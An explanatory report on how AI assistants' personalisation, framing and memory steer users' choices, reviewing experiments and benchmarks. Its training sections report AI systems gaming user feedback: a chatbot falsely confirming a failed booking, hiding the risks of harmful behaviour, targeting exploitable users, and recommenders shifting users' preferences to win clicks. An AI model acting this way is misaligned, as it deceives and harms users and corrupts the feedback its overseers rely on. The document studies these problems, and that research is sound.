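# How personalisation, conversational framing and memory in AI assistants steer users' choices, and how that influence is measured

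## What it means for an assistant to steer a choice

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, and people now ask them what to read, what to buy and where to eat. The way an assistant answers can change what the person does next. Research on this influence focuses mainly on three features. Personalisation means adapting the output to what the system has recorded or inferred about the user. Conversational framing is how a reply presents the options, including their order, the length and tone of each description, and any warnings, praise or omissions. Memory is information about a user that an assistant keeps from past conversations and uses in later ones.

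Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a novel to take on holiday, and it suggests three. A new thriller comes first, with four lively sentences about its plot. A family saga comes second, described as "long, but rewarding", and a comic novel comes last, with half a line. She buys the thriller, which the assistant included because it has a stored note that she enjoys crime fiction.

An assistant steers a choice when it changes what a person chooses, compared with what they would have chosen had the system behaved differently, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a reader might buy a thriller after an assistant, using a saved note about her, lists it with a saga and a comic novel. If she would have picked the thriller from any list, the reply did not steer her. If she would have picked the saga had it come first, the order steered her. If she would have picked the comic novel had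 the note been deleted, the memory steered her. Some book has to come first, so there is no neutral reply to compare with, and a claim about steering is incomplete without a stated alternative. Steering is not a fault in itself, and good librarians do it routinely.

### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Several older words cover parts of what "steering" means here. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes them as follows. The right-hand column applies each word to the holiday novel.

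| Term | Meaning | The holiday novel |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour | Any reply designed to sell her the thriller |
| Rational persuasion | Persuasion by open argument from facts and evidence, which she can weigh for herself | Pointing out that it is short enough for the flight |
| Manipulation | Persuasion that deliberately gets round or weakens her ability to reason | Hinting that a real crime fan would be ashamed to miss it |
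| Deception | Manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief | Inventing a prize that it never won |
| Nudging | Changing the arrangement in which she meets the options | Putting it at the top |
| Coercion | Restricting her options by force | Refusing to let her order anything else |

Researchers disagree about where nudging ends and manipulation begins. Akbulut and colleagues treat them as separate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says some nudges might be beneficial manipulations, such as making organ donation opt-out instead of opt-in, which greatly increases registrations because of inertia and the effort of changing a default. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly treats placing fruit at eye level in a supermarket as well-intentioned manipulation. It also cites a definition by Susser and colleagues, in which online manipulation changes a person's decisions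 through deception or trickery, by altering the options they perceive or how they perceive them. Under that definition, putting the thriller first is manipulative only if it involves deception or trickery.

The dispute matters for law and ethics because order and emphasis are what a chatbot controls most. It matters less for measurement, because an experimenter can test whether the order of three novels changes what people buy without first deciding what to call the effect.

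Steering also differs from persuasion and manipulation in that it can be unintentional. If training left a model describing thrillers at greater length than sagas, readers might choose more thrillers even though nobody at the company wanted them to.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. On their account, manipulation always causes process harm, even when it does not work, because it fails to respect a person's ability to deliberate. It causes outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests.

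Whether an assistant persuades someone fairly doesn't determine whether the outcome is good. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), the earlier paper behind these definitions, gives the example of an AI system that uses sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person then develops an eating disorder. A reader who was guilt-tripped into choosing the thriller, on the other hand, may love it.

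Outcome harm is also hard to establish. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* considers a definition on which an action harms someone overall if and only if they would have been better off without it. Like the definition of steering, this one depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. The stakes are low when someone is choosing a novel but high when they are choosing a pension or a medicine, and in those cases the outcome may take years to become clear.

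Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues give two reasons for measuring a model's behaviour as well as its outcomes. First, behaviour is what a developer can reliably observe before release, and attempts at manipulation may hurt people whether or not they succeed. Second, if manipulative behaviour turned out to correlate closely with changes in what people believe and do, developers could use it to estimate a model's effect before releasing it. They also say that small harms to individuals could add up to a large one across a society, which a threshold of significant harm might miss.

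### Feeds, chatbots and companion apps

A recommendation feed is a list of posts, videos or products that an algorithm selects and orders for each user. The software gathers candidate items, predicts how the user will respond to each (a click, a purchase, an hour of viewing) and puts those with the highest predictions at the top. Collaborative filtering, a long-established way to make these predictions, shows people what others with similar histories chose, because people with similar histories tend to like similar things. According to ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, a think-tank report broadly favourable to personalisation, Amazon introduced a version of this method in 1998, and by 2016 Netflix was attributing more than 80 percent of viewing to recommendations. That figure includes viewing by people who would have searched for the same series anyway, so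 it does not measure steering, though it is often taken as a measure of influence.

A chatbot can describe options as well as rank them, whereas a feed mostly relies on the publisher's description of a book. The chatbot generates its reply from the conversation so far, any stored notes that the software adds, and a system prompt, which is a set of operator instructions placed before the conversation and normally hidden from the user. Anything the reply leaves out appears nowhere on the screen, while someone using a feed can scroll down to see more.

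Companion apps are chatbots that companies sell as a friend, partner or confidant. They use the same kind of language model as other assistants, but add a persona with a name and a consistent manner, and a relationship that continues from day to day. The recommendation for the thriller then comes from a companion the user may have talked to every evening for a year. The companion can also influence the user's choice of whether to keep talking at all.

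### What assistants remember and do in late 2026

Assistants can now draw on much more than the stored profile in the example. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can use past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. It can also use remembered details to word a web search, so a note about diet affects which restaurants the search finds before ChatGPT replies. Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts, though Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that health, religion, politics and similar subjects are left out unless the user opts in. On 13 November, Google (2026) announced that US users of Gemini could connect Google Wallet and get answers informed by their spending habits. They could already connect Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube history. Meta's agent Muse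 goes further, according to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which reports internal instructions for it to map users and their contacts, including people who have never used Muse.

Users can inspect some of this. Gemini now has a summary of what it remembers from conversations (Davies, 2026, *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary*), and ChatGPT has one too. But OpenAI says its summary may omit details and the sources listed under a reply may not show every factor that shaped it, so a reader who wonders why the thriller came first may not be able to find out.

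Several assistants can also act on the choice. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, reached its $20-a-month tier on 2 December (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). They can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which opened first to US subscribers on the more expensive Pro plan (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*). Google has made Gemini's task mode free in six countries, and in the US it can phone businesses and pay by card (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). Meta's Muse fills in forms and negotiates for its users, and according to *Introducing Muse* (2026), it asks before it buys anything.

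Approval of this kind protects users against unwanted purchases more than against steering. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that the user checks the items, the total and the card, then passes a security check such as a fingerprint scan. The approval step does not cover the books the agent passed over. Some options drop out for reasons unrelated to the user. Amazon, for example, does not let outside agents buy on its site. OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time. An agent could then make the whole choice before the user saw any of it.

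### Why a truthful answer can still steer

Developers routinely test whether a model's statements are true. These tests catch deception that relies on false statements, but they miss most of what happened to the woman with the holiday novel. Suppose the thriller did win a prize, reviewers did admire its ending, and the saga does run to 900 pages, but the reply omits that the saga won a bigger prize and that the thriller is nearly as long. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct. Steering is a difference between the choices that two replies would produce, so checking the accuracy of a single reply can't reveal it.

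An assistant can steer a choice even when what it remembers about the user is accurate. Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, imagines an assistant that remembers a user craves chocolate under stress and adds some to the shopping list in a hard week. The memory is correct, but the shopper might not have bought chocolate if the assistant hadn't added it.

Akbulut and colleagues make a related point about benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems on which developers score models. Benchmarks can record what a model does under different instructions, but not whether manipulation succeeds, because that depends on a person changing their view. Simulated users help only to the extent that they behave like real ones. In one condition of the experiments, the system prompt gave the model a hidden goal and told it to argue for one side, but also told it not to invent misinformation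 or deceive the participant. A model can follow all of those instructions, so the experimenters had to look at what participants then believed and did.

### How experiments estimate the difference

Experimenters compare groups because the same woman can't choose once from each reply with no memory of the first. A computer might assign each of 1,000 readers at random to one of two replies. Half see the thriller first. The other half, the control group, see the three novels in shuffled order, and their choices stand in for what would have happened otherwise. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, taste and everything else, including things nobody thought to ask about.

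If 150 of the 500 people in the control group choose the thriller and 200 of the 500 in the other group do, the shares are 30% and 40%, a difference of 10 percentage points (pp). This is also a rise of a third, which sounds much larger.

Two groups will differ a little by luck even if the order has no effect. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty: it is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true difference in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. For two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ in groups of size *n*, the usual formula is

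(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

Here that gives 10 percentage points plus or minus about 6, or a range of 4 to 16. With only 50 readers in each group and the same percentages, the range would be about −9 to 29. Because this includes zero, the experiment could not rule out that the order made no difference.

Many studies record answers on a scale. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, had participants rate their belief from 0 to 100. To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much people's answers vary. If the SD is 20 points and one group averages 4 points higher than the control group, the effect is 0.2 SD. When answers follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile.

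Some readers will close the window before they see any novels. Excluding these readers could bias the comparison, since those who leave may differ from those who stay. Researchers therefore often report the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned to a condition, whether or not people received the treatment.

How to interpret a measured effect depends on what the control group did. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control participants read information cards instead of talking to the model, and the cards also favoured one side. The difference between the groups therefore shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, not the effect of one-sided information compared with none.

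An average can also completely hide the effect of personalisation. Suppose stored notes push crime readers towards the thriller and history readers towards the saga, and as many people switch to the thriller as away from it. The thriller's share is then 30% both with and without the notes, a difference of 0 pp, even though many people chose a different book because of them. To detect this effect, a researcher has to work out which title each person's profile would put first, then compare how often people choose that title when the assistant uses the profile and when it does not.

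## Why systems trained on clicks and approval may change what users want

Ordinary training may produce steering that nobody intended. Developers often train feeds and chatbots by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries different outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with the highest rewards. The reward might be a click or a good rating. It depends on what users did, regardless of what made them want to do it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a feed scored on predicting clicks can therefore improve its score either by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

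An invented example shows when a system can get more clicks by changing what a user wants. A feed can show a reader varied content, which she clicks 50% of the time, or narrow content on one subject. She clicks the narrow content 40% of the time for the first 10 showings, then 80% of the time once she has acquired a taste for it. Over 10 showings, varied content gets 5 clicks on average and narrow content gets 4. Over 50 showings, varied content gets 25 and narrow content gets 4 + (0.8 × 40) = 36. Narrow content moves ahead at the 14th showing, so changing her taste only benefits a system that maximises clicks over at least 14 showings. We can't tell from her clicks whether she has developed a passion or a compulsion.

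In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) produced this behaviour in a simulation. Their recommender had 30 chances to show a user a political article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click their own side's, up to 75%. With left-wing users, the trained recommender first tested their leanings, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and later got more clicks on left-wing ones. It exploited the effect with every type of user except the centrist.

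The simulation shows that training can find a polarising effect if there is one. It can't show that real feeds polarise people, because the researchers built the effect into their simulated users. Kasirzadeh and Evans also give a precise test for it, which is whether the same training would have produced different recommendations if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

### A model of preferences that change

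In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to forecast such changes before a company releases a recommender. Their model describes each item and each user's tastes as a list of numbers, one for each feature an item can have.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *t* | The time step; the feed shows one list of items at each step |
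| *s*ₜ | The slate, meaning the list of items on show |
| *x*ₜ | The item the user picks, described by its features |
| *u*ₜ | The user's preferences, meaning how much they value each feature |
| *r*ₜ(*u*) = *u* · *x*ₜ | Engagement: the value of the picked item under preferences *u*, found by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results |
| *z*ₜ | The user's whole internal state, which includes *u*ₜ and anything else that affects later behaviour |
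| π | The policy, a rule that chooses the next slate from all earlier slates and picks |

At each step the policy shows a slate, the user picks an item, and the user's state moves from *z*ₜ to *z*ₜ₊₁ in a way that depends on the slate. The model assumes a known formula for the pick, in which the probability of choosing item *x* is proportional to *p*(*x*) × exp(*c* × *u*ₜ · *x*), where *p*(*x*) is the item's share of the slate and *c* is how consistently the user chooses what they value most.

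A platform records slates and picks but never *u*ₜ or *z*ₜ, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on past slates and picks to estimate the user's next preferences. The formula turns those preferences into a predicted pick, and training reduces the error between the predicted and actual picks. To forecast the effect of a new policy, the researchers used it to choose a slate, sampled a simulated pick, added both to the history and repeated the process.

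A forecast doesn't say whether a change is bad. The researchers compare it with "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate is no change at all, so that the user keeps the initial preferences *u*₀. Another is the change that would happen if the feed showed items at random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. If *v*ₜ stands for the preferences the user would have had under a safe shift, the distance from it is

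*D* = Σₜ E[*r*ₜ(*u*ₜ) − *r*ₜ(*v*ₜ)],

where Σₜ adds up the steps and E is the average over chance. *D* is large when people pick things under the new policy that they would have valued much less with their safe preferences. In the invented example, treating the chance of a click as value, narrow content is worth 0.8 to the reader after the tenth showing but only 0.4 by her initial taste. The 40 later showings therefore add up to a distance of 16.

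The penalised recommender maximises

Σₜ E[*r*ₜ(*u*ₜ) + ν₁*r*ₜ(*u*₀) + ν₂*r*ₜ(*n*ₜ)],

where *n*ₜ stands for the preferences that would develop under random recommendations, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights that the designer sets. Giving credit for value under the safe preferences amounts, after rescaling, to subtracting the distances. The weights matter a great deal. By the reader's initial taste, 50 narrow showings are worth 20 and 50 varied ones 25. If the designer gives that second score a weight of *w*, narrow content totals 36 + 20*w* and varied content 25 + 25*w*, so the penalty changes the recommendation only if *w* is above 2.2.

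Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could gain by shifting other users toward those tastes. The table gives total engagement over an interaction, judged by three sets of preferences. "Short-sighted" recommenders optimise for only the next step.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
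|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement from items that had no value to users, judged by their initial tastes. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss the paper calls slight.

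These recommenders trained on the simulation's true rules, which no company would have. When the researchers trained and scored the unpenalised far-sighted recommender using only their learned model of users, its estimated sum was 7.17, but its true sum was 3.36. For the penalised one, the estimate was 15.15 and the true sum was 15.52. The ranking stayed the same, but the estimate was least accurate for the unpenalised recommender, which was the most important one to detect.

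### Influence without planning ahead

Real systems may not plan this far ahead, but they can still change their users. Recommenders have traditionally optimised for users' immediate responses, although YouTube and Meta have both worked on reinforcement learning for longer-term engagement.

Some later work treats the recommender and the user as a dynamical system, a set of quantities with rules for how each one changes from step to step. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a recommender whose algorithm assumes that tastes never change. The user's taste ψₜ nonetheless moves towards each recommended item *w*ₜ:

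ψₜ₊₁ = ψₜ + βₜ(*w*ₜ − ψₜ).

Here βₜ is the user's sensitivity, which shrinks over time because established tastes tend to settle. If a reader's taste for thrillers is 0.5, a thriller counts as 1 and βₜ is 0.1, one recommendation moves the taste to 0.55. The algorithm also updates its estimate of the reader's taste and recommends more of what it estimates the reader likes. On average, tastes drift towards the mix of items recommended. Lankireddy and colleagues find that recommenders that rely more on their current estimate, and explore less, can polarise users' preferences.

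In another model, by Rossi and colleagues (2021), recommendations made a user's opinions more extreme, and extreme opinions increased engagement, according to the summary in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025). *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who try to limit the drift in their own opinions when they decide whether to click. Each result depends on the modeller's assumption about how people change.

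Looking further ahead doesn't always make things worse, either. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement now but erodes trust in the feed. A recommender that considers only the next step always shows clickbait, while one with a longer horizon would avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon can also favour variety, the opposite of what happens in the invented example. The recommender in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), for instance, filters out categories that a user has seen too often.

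Short-sightedness is also hard to guarantee. Krueger and colleagues trained many short-sighted recommenders in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although each recommender ignored its long-run effects, those effects still influenced which recommenders were copied, and users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further than without the replacement. A company that keeps whichever version of its feed retains the most users after a month may be selecting for influence in much the same way.

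### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Training on approval creates the same incentive as training on clicks. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), human feedback remains central to training chatbots, and most of the data capture short-term preferences. Feedback can also come directly from users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that Meta trained a chatbot partly on heart reactions and got up to 28% more of them in a live test.

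In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested where training on user ratings could lead. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, as the chatbot. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Training pushed the chatbot towards its replies in the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from those in the bottom sixteenth. Conversations lasted one or two turns, in four settings: therapy-style talk, booking tickets, advice about risky behaviour, and politics.

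Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, and users gave low ratings to replies that admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to question whether the user should go at all. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did had a good experience in the simulation, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

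They also trained the therapy chatbot on a mix of users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from notes about their character and gave such encouragement only to them. In another version, half the users were exploitable in this way, and the chatbot learned to tell them apart even though the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. A harmless detail in an assistant's memory could therefore lead it to treat someone differently. Standard tests may miss this. The chatbot trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original model on benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

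Two fixes only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the one about feeds. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because the chatbot exploits how users already give ratings and does not need to change their preferences in any lasting way. When they rewarded the chatbot over as many as 10 steps, training became unstable and harm was not significantly higher than with one or two steps.

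The simulated users' behaviour is also an assumption, since the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what those users would reward. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real people need to respond as the simulated users do. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the US and found that the simulated users made AI agents look less successful than they were on the hardest tasks and more successful on moderately hard ones.

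*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) suggests that what models learn from simulated customers' approval can also work on real people. El and Zou trained models to write product descriptions that simulated customers would choose. Real people then compared one trained model's descriptions with the original model's, and said the trained model's version would make them more likely to buy in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The share of that model's descriptions that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60% after training. The human test measured stated intentions, not purchases.

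### Which changes are unwanted

People's preferences also change for good reasons. Krueger and colleagues say designers shouldn't try to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Penalising any shift from a user's initial preferences would count against a feed that introduced someone to opera. Comparing the feed with random recommendations might also count against it, since those might never have led the person to opera. Carroll and colleagues accepted this drawback in their 2022 model, which they deliberately designed to err on the side of caution.

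Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine a user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. Over three or more steps, a system rewarded for Bob's reaction at each moment does best by always showing him conspiracy theories. Most people would object to this. But the same scores could describe someone who dreads exercise and comes to love it, so the scores alone don't show whether the influence is welcome.

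The paper compares eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and finds problems with all of them. Using Bob's final preferences gives the system even more incentive to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Using his initial preferences protects him if he starts as a sceptic, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one. Relying on initial preferences can even encourage the system to change someone. For example, an assistant that serves a man's ambition to be a poet may lead him into a life he then hates.

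The most cautious option allows only policies that every possible version of the user would like at least as much as having no system. In Bob's case, the only such policy is to do nothing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, though they note that people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem. Developers still have to choose, and those who build a feed to maximise clicks over time are implicitly counting the preferences users have at each moment, including any the feed has produced.

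## How stored memories change an assistant's answers

Suppose that in March the woman with the holiday novel tells an assistant she read three detective stories while she was ill, because there was nothing else in the house. The software passes the conversation to a language model, which extracts a note: "User enjoys crime fiction." In July she opens a new conversation and asks for something to read on the beach. The software inserts the note before her question in the model's input, and the model lists the thriller first. The note doesn't include why she read the detective stories, so the model can't take that into account.

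Some memory systems search their stored notes and add only those that resemble the new question. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest these assistants usually add the same set of notes to every conversation. With that design, the model receives a note about crime fiction even when the user asks about her pension.

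A stored memory may be a note the user asked for ("remember that I'm vegetarian") or one the system saved without being asked. The system can also build a profile, a summary of the user that a model writes from many conversations. It might include a preference for easy reads that the user never stated. Third parties can also plant false memories that bias an assistant's later recommendations.

### What ChatGPT saves

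In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the US. The users requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. The files record each memory update, so the researchers could trace an entry back to the message that triggered it.

Only 84 entries (4%) followed an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "note that", so they would have missed requests phrased in other ways. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that direct commands prompted a similar share, 4.64% of 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates.

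Dash and colleagues found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of memory entries. About 7% contained data the law specially protects, such as details about health or religion. ChatGPT had saved health information about 35% of the participants, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asks.

About half the entries (52%) had psychological content, usually a wish or preference. Most of this content was probably based on what users had said. GPT-4o, which the researchers used to rate the entries, classed 77% of all entries as stating or paraphrasing what the user had said, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is plausible but could be wrong. The figures for personal data are less certain than those for psychological content,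 because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on personal data and 93% on psychological content.

### Agreement with and without a user's history

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested how a user's history affects a model's answers. Thirty-eight US students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked several models new questions, with and without each student's history.

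The study measured two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy means being too agreeable or flattering. Perspective sycophancy means presenting a subject too much from the user's point of view, which a model can do without saying the user is right.

To measure agreement, the researchers used ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum. In each case, forum members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The researchers gave some models the student's actual conversations in one condition and a memory profile that a model had condensed from those conversations in another.

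| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with the conversations | Change with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 pp | +45 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 pp | +33 pp |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 pp | +16 pp |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 pp | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With the profile, Gemini's rate more than doubled.

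In three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that this was because the profile came with a prompt telling the model to personalise its reply, and the conversations did not. Since the researchers introduced the profile and the instruction together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student also raised agreement by 5 to 15 points in three models, so knowledge of the user was not the whole cause.

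To measure perspective sycophancy, the students read pairs of explanations of US political topics, one written with their conversations as context and one without, and rated how close each was to their own views on a four-point scale. The conversations made no significant difference on average, but they did when the model could guess the student's politics. Students rated explanations from a model with a very accurate guess closer to their views than those from a model that had declined to guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers did not test profiles on this task.

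### When a note records a mistaken belief

Several benchmarks test whether a mistaken belief from one conversation affects answers in another. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) built one called MIST from 598 questions on science, medicine and everyday morality. For each question, two language models acted out a short conversation in which a user expressed a misconception that pointed to a particular wrong answer. The researchers gave the conversation to a commercial memory system, which extracted notes, and then gave a model those notes along with the question. They counted a failure when a model that had answered correctly with no history switched to the wrong answer the user had favoured.

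When GPT-5.2 had the whole conversation, it changed its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions. With notes from a memory system called Mem0, it did so on 41.2%, and with two other systems, MemOS and Zep, on 34.3% and 18.1%. Mem0 supplied only 1.3 notes per moral question on average. The increase was much smaller for science and medicine questions, where the rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

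The paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose 25-fold, from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with notes from Mem0, a difference of 38.6 points. The multiple is so large partly because the starting rate was so low. GPT-5.2's rate on science and medicine more than tripled with Mem0, but the difference was only 2.4 points.

Bensal and colleagues also measured the effect of the notes separately from that of the instructions, which Jain and colleagues could not do. On the moral questions, models switched 12.6% of the time when they read the conversation as plain text with a minimal prompt. Using the prompt meant for memories raised this to 21.4%. Replacing the conversation with extracted notes raised it more, to 27.7% with the minimal prompt and 31.2% with the memory prompt. Notes tend to keep the user's opinion and lose what the assistant said against it. With Mem0, the failure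 rate was almost the same whether the assistant in the original conversation pushed back (42.1%) or was supportive (43.7%). It fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake after the assistant pushed back.

Extraction can't explain every case, though. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid memories in longer simulated conversations and tested seven memory systems on five tasks. A model had to keep a user's beliefs out of factual answers, avoid applying a preference where it didn't belong, put evidence above preference, notice when a preference had changed, and use a preference when it was relevant. On the factual questions, a failure meant following the misleading memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this 18.7% of the time with no memory and 32.7% with the full conversation, which was about the same as with the best memory system. The rates for the memory systems ranged from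 32.0% to 42.7%.

An assistant can retrieve the right memory and still answer badly. When users had changed a preference, the memory system A-Mem gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, both the old and the new version in almost 99% of cases, but the model answered correctly in only 24% of those cases.

These benchmarks use conversations that researchers designed, and most start with preselected memories. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, instead let AI agents decide what to save. In one task, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right. The software then deletes the conversation but keeps the agent's notes. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client. Across 16 models, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not.

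Part of that gap could arise because a model that tends to agree with a claim is more likely both to save it and to repeat it. Comparing runs of the same task narrowed the gap, but only to 28.4 points. The wording of the notes may add to the problem, because in 38.8% of runs the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning a passing opinion into a settled fact about the user.

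Newer models failed much less often. On one of the two agent platforms, the overall failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol, so results for the older models in the other benchmarks may overstate how often current assistants fail. The newest models from four developers still failed more often with a saved claim (40.8% of runs) than without one (16.8%).

### When a note has nothing to do with the question

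An accurate note can also make an answer worse if it is irrelevant. PersistBench tests for this by giving a model between 4 and 16 notes about an invented user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, the model fails if a note about one part of the user's life inappropriately affects an answer about another, which Pulipaka and colleagues call leakage. In another 200, it fails if it defers to the user's beliefs when it should be objective. A further 100 cases test whether the model uses a note that would help.

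Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best on both, with 4% and 59%. These rates do not show how often assistants fail in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail and kept the most effective ones. They also generated three replies to each question and counted a failure if any of them was bad. A model that gave a bad reply 20% of the time would fail about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³) if each attempt were independent.

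The benchmark shows that leakage depends on which notes are stored. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped the notes between cases, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its former rate.

In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) compared models with people. Their benchmark, RPEval, pairs a request with a stored preference, and the task is to judge whether the preference should be ignored, support the answer or determine it. For example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. A wrong judgement counts as a failure.

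When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people were right 86% of the time and the four models 6% to 38% of the time. GPT-5 was right only 12% of the time, even though it was prompted to consider whether the preference applied. When the preference should have determined the answer, GPT-5 was right 82% of the time, so it tended to use whatever it had read. When there were several preferences to judge at once, people judged all of them correctly in 73% of cases and the models in 2% to 6%.

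### Reducing the effect, and what it costs

Deleting every note would prevent all of these failures, but the assistant would also forget useful facts, such as that a user is vegetarian. A good test of a remedy therefore measures both how many failures it prevents and how much useful information it removes.

| Remedy | Effect on failures | Effect on useful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model that notes may be mistaken (Bensal and colleagues) | Switches to the wrong moral answer fell from 41.0% to 26.5% | Accuracy on a recall test fell from 73.6% to 72.6% |
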